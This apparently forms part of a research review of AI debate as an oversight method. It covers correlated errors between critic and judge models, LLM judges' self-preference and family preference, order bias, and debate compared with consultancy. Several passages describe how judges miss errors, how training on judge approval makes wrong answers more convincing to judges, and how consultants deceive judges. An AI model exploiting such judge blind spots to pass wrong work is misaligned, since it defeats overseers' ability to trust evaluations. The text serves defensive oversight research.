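Both parties can miss at most 40 of the same flawed answers, because the overlap can't exceed the number missed by the party that misses fewer. The correlation is then about 0.76, which is the maximum because two parties that miss different numbers of flaws can't have identical misses. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore about two-thirds of the way from independence to the worst case.

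Replacing the critic changes its miss rate as well as the correlation. The table keeps the same judge and tries four invented critics.

| Critic | Critic's miss rate | Correlation with judge | Wrong answers that escape, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the judge | 20% | 0.5 | 30 |
| Different family, equally good | 20% | 0.3 | 23 |
| Different family, somewhat weaker | 30% | 0.3 | 31 |
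| Different family, much weaker | 40% | 0.3 | 37 |

The somewhat weaker critic already cancels the benefit of the lower correlation. A developer who switches model families to gain independence, without checking how good the new critic is, may end up with a worse system.

### Error consistency and CAPA

Raw agreement is a poor measure of whether two models make the same mistakes. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions, simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this, called **error consistency**. Vision researchers introduced it in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. It is

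k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if they were independent. For accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the observed share is 84 per cent, then k = (0.84 − 0.74) / 0.26, or about 0.38. These two models are both wrong on 7 per cent of questions, compared with 2 per cent if they were independent. The correlation ρ between their errors is 0.42, so values of k and ρ aren't interchangeable.

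Error consistency counts any two wrong answers as agreement, but for debate it matters whether they are the same wrong answer. If the right answer is 14, a proposer who says 12 and a critic who believes the answer is 15 are both wrong, but the critic will still object.

Goel and colleagues therefore developed **CAPA** (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) for multiple-choice questions. It uses the same formula but counts agreement only when the models favour the same option. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Two models that split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 between two options pick different answers but hardly differ, and CAPA reflects that. For each question, observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. With m options per question, chance agreement is

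a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option.

To continue the example, suppose each question has four options and each model puts all its probability on one of them. Both models are right on 77 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 7 per cent. They choose the same wrong option on 4 per cent of all questions and different wrong options on 3 per cent. Observed agreement is then 0.81 and chance agreement is 0.72 + 0.02/3, or about 0.727, so CAPA is about 0.30.

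The chance term assumes that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. But exam writers often include one especially tempting wrong option, so two unrelated models that both choose it will look more alike than they are.

### Similar judges are more lenient

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study three questions about AI oversight. The first was whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing a reference answer. The 8,707 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions in 14 subjects. The researchers measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

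Judges marked more answers correct when the answers came from models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since capable judges tend to resemble other capable models. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and remained statistically significant for all of them. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions, with 51 per cent against 41. Judges also favoured similar models from outside their own family.

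Goel and colleagues also studied how similarity affects weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from labels written by a weaker one. They paired four weak models (1 to 3 billion parameters) with three strong ones (7 to 9 billion) on 15 language tasks, for a total of 180 training runs. The strong models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 per cent before training to 82.5 per cent after it, while their weak supervisors averaged 79.2 per cent.

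Strong models gained more from training by a weak supervisor on tasks where the two models' errors differed more (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap). They also learned some things that correct labels would not have taught them. Strong models trained by the weak supervisor correctly answered 42 per cent of the questions that the supervisor got right and a strong model trained on correct labels got wrong. Debate training also uses verdicts from a weaker model, so debaters might also learn more from a judge with different knowledge, but Goel and colleagues did not test debate. Their results are also only correlations, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

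### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers, using the benchmarks MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

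Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. Among 349 models on Hugging Face, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. This result is only partly independent of the earlier one, because both teams used the Hugging Face leaderboard.

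Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting the developers or model families in a system may overstate its diversity.

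Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the evidence to newer models in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, which tested 18 models from six families. For each pair, they used the other 16 models to estimate how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was, which addresses the main weakness of CAPA. They then looked for more joint failures than these factors would produce, giving more weight to easy questions, where two failures are more surprising. They found shared errors among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three different developers. Judges also tended to endorse more of a model's wrong answers when they shared more errors with it, with a correlation of about 0.5 on a separate set of questions and 0.45 on mathematics problems. However, only three models served as judges.

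Two other studies disagree about how similar the leading families are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It cites earlier research for a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. An unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of the correlation may come from the questions rather than the models. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), one cluster of models had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, but Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, had a correlation of only 0.12. With 62 tasks, the true value for that pair could plausibly be from about −0.1 to 0.4.

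The recent studies compare small groups of models, so they show that current models from different developers can share many errors, but not that their errors are still becoming more similar. Even if they are, fewer errors may get past both models as models improve. If two models each miss 30 per cent of flaws, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, about 15 per cent of flaws get past both. If their successors each miss 10 per cent, with a correlation of 0.6, only about 6 per cent do. But the second check becomes less valuable, because the second model now catches only 36 per cent of the first one's misses, down from 49 per cent. This matters most when developers give better models harder work, because the miss rates may then rise again while the correlation stays high.

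### How much does another family help?

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families judge the same true and false claims. They read the verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

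The formula for joint misses explains these small effects. About half of the joint errors came from the first term, p₁p₂, which depends only on how often each model is wrong. Two of the five families each contained only one model, a relatively inaccurate one, which made the mixed pairs look worse. Without those families, the best result was still a gain of about one percentage point, and it disappeared in comparisons between models of similar size. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across pairs and datasets, so a family label is a weak basis for choosing a pair.

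*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models check one another's written solutions on nine benchmarks. It measured "verifier gain", the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the accuracy of all solutions. If a solver is right 60 per cent of the time and 75 per cent of the solutions that the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family, smaller when it was another model from the same family, and smallest when models checked their own work. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong ones from other families.

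The two studies' results may differ because Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims that none of the models had written. A checker that reads a solution may also find reasoning like its own more persuasive. A critic in a debate reads what the proposer wrote, so the results of Lu and colleagues are probably the better guide to choosing a critic. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models check their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a mistaken check were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so these checkers were least reliable on the answers that a critic would need to catch.

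Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all generated by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. Of the errors found by either review in a pair, both reviews found 52 per cent when they came from the same model, compared with 37 to 46 per cent when they came from different models. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a different model but a cheaper one, did no better than another session of Claude. The study was small, and the records of the same-model reviews lack the raw model output, so the exact percentages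 deserve some caution.

### Errors that training makes convincing

These experiments all used errors that models happened to make or that researchers planted, but training against a judge can produce errors that the judge is especially likely to accept. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts. The model wrote several answers to each school mathematics problem, judged them without seeing the correct answers, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. To keep the model's accuracy low, Zhou had it answer in a format that left little room for reasoning.

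After two rounds of training that rewarded the judge's approval, the judge passed 94% of answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, so rewarding the judge's verdicts had caused the gap to widen. Other judges that had played no part in the training also accepted the new errors.

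| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The Qwen model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma | 76% | 92% |
| All three must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures are from the most favourable of three runs. Across all three, the strict panel accepted an average of 65 per cent of the wrong answers after training. Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share to 73 per cent.

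The panel did so badly mostly because each judge was far too lenient, and only partly because the judges shared errors. If the three had erred independently at the rates in the last column, all three would still have accepted about 47 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with the actual 55 per cent.

Changing the procedure worked much better than changing the model family. When Zhou told the Qwen judge to work out the answer for itself before deciding, it still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers. It accepted 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, which was visible in both cases. The same model could solve 93 per cent of the problems when allowed to reason, so it was capable of rejecting nearly all of these errors. The apparent blind spot common to three families was largely active entanglement, with the proposed answer influencing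 the judge.

This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem, but debate is meant for problems the judge can't solve. On programming tasks, the smallest judge did slightly worse when it committed to an answer first, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. The size of the effect also depends on how often the trained model is wrong, because the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the model's share of wrong answers. When Qwen models could reason at length and got most problems right, the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13.

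Zhou's experiment also had no opponent, so it resembles consultancy, as Zhou acknowledges. A critic might have pointed out the arithmetic mistakes that the judges missed. But a critic that assesses answers the way these judges do could be fooled too, so it seems sensible to have the critic write its own solution before it reads the proposer's.

### Comparing pairs on the actual task

A critic or judge from a different model family will usually share fewer errors with the other models in a debate, but it will still share many. The most direct way to choose is to collect answers known to be wrong, have each candidate critic and judge assess them separately, and count how many both miss. This takes a fairly large sample. If both miss 30 of 200 wrong answers, the true rate could be from about 10 to 20 per cent, so 200 answers might not be enough to distinguish the first two critics in the table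 of invented critics.

Often nobody knows which answers are wrong. For such cases, Gorbett and colleagues propose asking each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is. The share of pairs of claims on which this happens is a lower bound on how often the models accept the same false claim.

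The bound can be far too low, because the test can't distinguish a model that is right from one that is consistently wrong, such as one that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" when the reverse is true. On three of the four datasets where the researchers could build such pairs of claims, the test detected only 5 to 39 per cent of the false claims that both probes accepted. A low count is therefore little evidence that two models' errors are independent, though a high count is a good reason to reject the pair.

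## Choosing the judge: preference for its own model family

A judge that shares the proposer's mistake about the tree program will approve the program no matter which model wrote it, but better knowledge of trees would correct that error. A judge from the proposer's model family might instead know the right bound but find the proposer's explanation more convincing than the same explanation in another model's words. Better knowledge of trees might not change that preference.

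A judge's preference for its own model's text is easy to confuse with shared errors in data. One commenter on the EA Forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* points out that marking an answer partly means answering the question yourself and comparing. Two copies of one model agree more often than two different models do, so a judge will mark its copy's answers correct more often even if it has no preference for the text. A developer can separate the effects by using only questions that the judge reliably answers correctly by itself. Shared errors can explain little of any extra support the judge gives its copy on those questions.

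### Self-preference

Researchers first studied **self-preference** in the narrow sense, a judge's preference for its own text. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models could recognise their own writing and tended to prefer it. Other teams soon found the same tendency, but many measured it by counting how often a judge chose its own answer, which a good model may do because its answer is better.

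A judge's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will pick many wrong ones, and some of those will be its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies with a control group to allow for this. Uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference on average, and the results of half the experiments were no longer statistically significant.

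Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten. Each model then chose between its own answer and another scored within a quarter of a point of it. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer in both display orders, then subtracted how often it chose an arbitrary answer in both orders when neither was its own.

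Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer 74 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 43 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 19 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 42 per cent. Seven of the models were poor judges even when one answer was clearly better. Of the other 13, six clearly favoured their own answers and four clearly favoured others', so a capable judge isn't necessarily neutral.

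The baseline averages over other models' answers in every style, so a judge that likes long answers and also writes them will still appear to prefer its own answers. Yang and colleagues also could not separate a preference for the judge's own text from a preference for its model family's text.

Four strongly biased judges showed 31.5 per cent less self-preference on average when they chose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of these choices decided each verdict. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first did not reliably help.

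### Comparing judges on the same candidate

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) measured **family preference**, the extra support a judge gives to text from its own model family, in four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied a judge and answers to 194 open-ended prompts. Every judge compared every pair of families in both display orders, which gives 194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own answers, so any preference had to be for the family.

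In each judgment the winner got 1 point and the loser 0, and scores were averaged over the two orders. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0 per cent of the available points and the other families' answers an average of 46.0 per cent. This gap of 16 percentage points overstates the judge's bias, because Qwen wrote the best answers and the other three judges also gave them 54.4 per cent. The Qwen judge gave them only 7.6 percentage points more than the other judges did.

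The Yi judge also favoured its own family, by 7.6 points. It gave Yi's weak answers 49.7 per cent, while the other judges gave them only 42.1 per cent. Looking only at the Yi judge's own figures leads to the opposite mistake, which is to miss the bias, because it gave the other families 50.1 per cent and so seems neutral.

The algebra is short. Let P(j, c) be the share of points that judge j gives candidate family c:

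P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is how much better or worse than average all the judges together rate family c, and γ_jc is the extra support from this particular judge. Comparing the candidates within judge f gives 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff), which mixes quality with preference. Comparing the judges on candidate f gives 4/3 × γ_ff, because every judge is rating the same answers and b_f drops out. (The factor is 4/3 because the comparison group has three members, whose deviations must balance the fourth.)

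| Family | Points from its own family's judge | Points from the other three judges | Corrected lift, in points | Apparent bias within the judge, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |

The Llama lift differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding. The average lift was 6.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. The uncorrected figures correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers, so they mostly measured how well each family wrote.

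Awuni and colleagues also asked two annotators to compare a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Adding these verdicts to the analysis left the family effect about the same, although the annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items. A second run without compressed model weights gave an average lift of 6.6 points. The lift was positive in all 72 ways of analysing the data, but its size ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge reduced it to 3.7.

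The correction removes only the quality that the judges agree on. If a Qwen judge shares a misconception with Qwen's answers, it will still rate them higher than the other judges do, and this will count as family preference. The prompts included no code or mathematics problems with known answers, which could have distinguished shared misconceptions from family preference.

### Newer models

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight ranked their own answers higher, by 0.32 to 2.94 places.

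These results also show that win rates are a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 per cent of its rivals, but the panel as a whole also ranked that answer best, and the model's bias was a middling 0.97 places. The smaller Qwen model ranked its own answer above only 18.8 per cent of its rivals, but still ranked it too high.

Judges from a family ranked that family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. That average includes models' rankings of their own answers, so it doesn't show how much of the preference extends to other models in the family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, provides better evidence on this. Among models built on Qwen, nine of the 12 pairings of different models showed a positive preference.

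The medical study found self-preference in every judge, but Yang and colleagues found the reverse in nearly half of theirs. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, and doctors have not yet checked the medical rankings. A developer can't safely assume either result for a particular judge and has to test that judge.

### Familiar wording, names and character

Judges may prefer answers from their own model family because they favour text they find predictable. Awuni and colleagues measured predictability by the probability a judge assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in the first 400 characters of an answer. Judges gave tokens in their own family's answers a typical probability of about 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for other families'. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family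 fell by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116.

This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61 per cent of the preference, because predictable text may also be clearer, and shared training may separately make text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. A proper test would vary an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, made models' stories more predictable but barely changed how much the models preferred predictable stories when judging. But the models were weak judges. When asked which text was more creative, the post-trained versions could not reliably choose an intact story over a scrambled one.

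Authors' names explain little of a judge's preference for its own family. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges who had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by about 8 per cent. In *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, three open-weight reviewers saw identical code under different authors' names. OpenAI's gpt-oss was most lenient towards OpenAI names, but Qwen3.6, with English prompts, was harshest towards its own family and favoured Anthropic's. Hiding the debaters' names is easy, but it leaves most of the self-preference in place.

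Training also gives a model a character (stable dispositions and values), which can affect its verdicts. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained models to have different characters, had them score the same stories, and found that the judge's character shifted the scores. But judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family, and belonging to the author's family did not help a judge recognise the author's character. So two judges from the same family can disagree because of their training, and two from different families may have similar values. The effect may be smaller for factual questions, which leave less room for taste than stories do.

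Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that judges also mistake agreement with their own beliefs for quality. A bare assertion that matched what a model had learned to believe scored 6 or 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness. Fine-tuning models on a fictional character reproduced the bias, which is good evidence that training can cause it. The bias also appeared when models judged debates.

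### Preference leakage

A debater can resemble the judge even if different developers built them. Developers often train models on text that stronger models wrote. If the judge is related to the model that wrote the text, it may reward habits the debater picked up from that text. Dawei Li and colleagues called this **preference leakage** in 2025. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) lists three ways the judge and the model that wrote the text can be related: they are the same model, one descends from the other, or they belong to the same family.

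Suppose a developer fine-tunes a Llama debater on sample debates written by GPT-5.6, then chooses a GPT judge because it comes from another family. The judge may still favour the Llama debater over an opponent that never saw those samples. Most developers don't disclose where their training data came from, so outsiders may not be able to find out that this happened. If they have access to the judge's token probabilities, they can still measure how predictable each debater's text is to the judge. A large difference between the debaters is a warning sign that one was trained on text from the judge's family, but it isn't proof.

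### Order

Display order caused a bigger problem than family in the four-family study. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the judges reversed their verdict in 55.4 per cent of pairs. The rate was 42.1 per cent for Qwen, 47.3 for Llama, 53.4 for Yi and 78.8 for Gemma.

Random inconsistency can't easily explain reversal rates above 50 per cent. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, regardless of order, it reverses its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If a judge instead ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, it reverses its verdict with probability q² + (1 − q)². To produce Gemma's rate, q would have to be about 0.88.

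The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie. This stops the order from favouring either candidate, but it also discards any family preference in those pairs. In the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average family lift was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. The higher figure isn't a better estimate, because the consistent pairs came disproportionately from certain judges, especially Qwen. But a low measured preference is weak evidence of neutrality when the judge often reverses itself.

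Debates in which the debaters take turns have a form of the same problem, because one of them speaks last. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters wrote each round simultaneously, because earlier work had found that judges could favour the second speaker. The researchers also ran every debate with the arguments swapped. A proposer-critic debate doesn't allow this swap, because the critic has to read the answer first. A developer can instead check how often the judge sides with the critic when the answer is known to be right.

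### What cancels when the debaters are copies

Suppose a neutral judge picks the honest debater 60 per cent of the time, or at odds of 3 to 2, and family preference multiplies the odds of winning by 1.25 for a debater from the judge's own family. The four-family study found an effect of about that size, with judges giving their own families an average of 55 per cent of the points instead of an even 50.

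If Alice and Bob are copies of one model from the judge's family, the judge's preference helps both equally, and the honest debater still wins 60 per cent of the time. If only Alice belongs to the judge's family, she wins 65 per cent of debates instead of 60 when she is honest, and 45 per cent instead of 40 when she is dishonest.

The judge's average accuracy hardly changes in that case, provided Alice argues the honest side half the time, because the judge gets more debates right when she argues that side and fewer when she argues the other. A developer who checks only accuracy will therefore miss the preference. It shows up in Alice's overall win rate, which rises from 50 to 55 per cent. In training, the preference would reward her for belonging to the judge's model family.

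In consultancy, nothing cancels the preference. If a neutral judge would accept 40 per cent of a consultant's wrong answers, the same factor raises that to 45 per cent. A judge that reads an answer alone, as in RLAIF, has the same problem. In experiments that use one developer's models throughout, such as those by Elasky and colleagues, part of the benefit of adding a critic might come from cancelling a preference that a judge from another developer would not have had.

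Even when the debaters are copies of the same model, the judge's preference for its own family cancels only approximately. If predictable wording drives the preference, the judge will favour whichever side can make its case in more familiar words, and that side may have the conventional answer rather than the right one. The judge's bias towards arguments it already believes doesn't cancel, because it depends on the position being argued, and any errors the judge shares with the debaters also remain.

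This complicates the choice of a critic from another family. Such a critic may share fewer errors with the proposer, but a judge from the proposer's family will tend to overlook the proposer's errors, and one from the critic's family will tend to reject too many sound answers. A judge from a third family is the natural choice when the debaters come from different families, as long as it is accurate enough and has no close connection to either debater's training data.

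Researchers have observed effects of speaking order and of judges' beliefs in debates, but the evidence on family preference, predictable wording, character and preference leakage comes from judges rating separate answers. Kenton and colleagues did not isolate the cause of their Gemini judges' low ratings of GPT-3.5. No published experiment appears to have tested whether family preference cancels out when the debaters are copies of the same model, or measured its size in mixed debates or consultancy.

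In the 2026 experiments with human and AI judges, both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, so a judge's preference for its own model family should largely cancel out. In one comparison, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 per cent, although the second change could be due to chance. Family preference is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and a judge that treats the debaters equally can still judge badly.

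A direct test of mixed debates would be fairly simple. Alice and Bob would argue each question twice, swapping sides, and judges from several families would read the same transcripts. The extra support for Alice is her win rate under her own family's judge minus her win rate under the others. If the test compared two judges and their verdicts were independent, it would need about 900 transcripts to have a good chance of detecting extra support of 6.7 points. It would probably need fewer in practice, because judges who read the same debate tend to agree.

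## Testing whether debate beats simpler methods

A developer who has picked the models for a debate still has to decide whether the debate is worth running. The judge could instead answer the question itself, or read one model's answer and mark it right or wrong, and either would take less compute. Researchers have mostly compared these options by prompting existing models to debate, without training them on the verdicts. Such experiments can show whether an opponent's arguments help a judge, but not what debaters would learn to do to win.

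### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts such as science fiction stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write debates about these questions for human judges, first with one turn per debater and then with two. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Elasky and colleagues class both as experiments in which the judge could see the text.

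Michael and colleagues recruited skilled debaters, and 12 of their 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The judge couldn't see the story, only the arguments and short quotes that the software confirmed were genuine, and could end the session after any round. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. That difference is only just significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also added consultancy about four months into data collection, while the group of debaters was changing.

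The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. It debated poorly, and 35 per cent of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. It was also bad at lying, as judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 74 per cent when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. An opponent adds little when the consultant lies this badly, so debate may become more useful as models get better at misleading people.

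*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a large benefit with models as debaters. The strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds with a 900-word limit.

| Debaters or consultants | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
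|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

Khan and colleagues also held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of this selection. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win ten games for each one it loses. The judge was more accurate in debates between copies of a higher-rated debater, but less accurate in consultancy when the consultant was more persuasive. This is encouraging for debate, because training a model to win a judge's approval is likely to make it more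 persuasive in either format. But picking the best of 16 arguments applies much weaker pressure than training does.

### When the judge can see everything

These results depend partly on the hidden story. A judge who hasn't read it mainly needs facts, and a debater can sometimes settle the question with one genuine quote. The opponent helps by quoting passages the other side leaves out. Kenton and colleagues point out that Khan's judges did better with the quotes alone than with quotes and arguments, and that extra rounds of debate didn't help. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from finding evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning. In the debate about the tree program, the judge already had the whole program, and software couldn't verify a step of reasoning the way it can verify a quote.

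To find out how much the hidden text mattered, Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three, only the debaters could read an article about the question. The other six included mathematics, logic, science and questions with images. In these, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually a weaker model. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers.

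Debate beat consultancy in all three kinds of task. When the article was hidden, debate also beat the judge's unaided answers, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But every judge did better still when it could simply read the article.

On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 judged more accurately after a debate than alone (p = 0.037), but the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could be due to chance. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better without the debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges, and conclude that debate gave them little or no benefit over answering directly.

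They also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. The other twelve were about questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. In half of those, the dishonest debater interpreted ambiguous wording in whatever way suited its answer.

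### A consultant who has to defend a false answer

In all of these experiments the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which can greatly exaggerate debate's advantage. A judge who believed everything the consultant said would be right 50 per cent of the time under this rule. On Kenton's text questions with nothing hidden, the consultant's model picked the right answer 84 per cent of the time when left to choose, so the same judge would then score 84 per cent. A debate that produced 75 per cent accuracy would beat consultancy by 25 points if the consultant's answers were assigned, but lose by 9 points if the consultant chose them.

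The same arithmetic applies to Michael's human consultants, who defended the true answer half the time. Judges were right 60 per cent of the time when the consultant defended a false answer and, by implication, about 88 per cent of the time when the consultant defended the true one. If consultants had defended the true answer 86 per cent of the time, and judges had been just as accurate in each case, consultancy would have matched debate's 84 per cent accuracy.

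High accuracy in open consultancy can be misleading, because a judge who believes everything the consultant says catches none of its errors. When Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases where the consultant defended its own preferred answer, judges were about equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. In open debate, where a second model argues for the opposite answer, judges caught many more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Their overall accuracy was no higher than in open consultancy, and often lower.

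If the verdicts serve as rewards, catching more wrong answers may still justify rejecting more right ones. Accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues (2026) designed their experiments to avoid both problems. The judge sees the full problem and the proposed answer, the consultant defends an answer it wrote itself, and the critic may agree with the proposer. The experiments used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark where solvers must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid.

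In all five pairings, the debaters solved more problems than the judge. The gap was smallest for the larger of two Qwen pairs on code, where the debaters solved 74 per cent and the judge 65 per cent. It was largest for Gemini on the puzzles, where the debaters solved 62.5 per cent and the judge 12.5 per cent.

The researchers measured verdicts by **macro-F1**, because a judge can be fairly accurate just by approving everything when most answers are right. F1 measures how well a judge identifies one class of answers:

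F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

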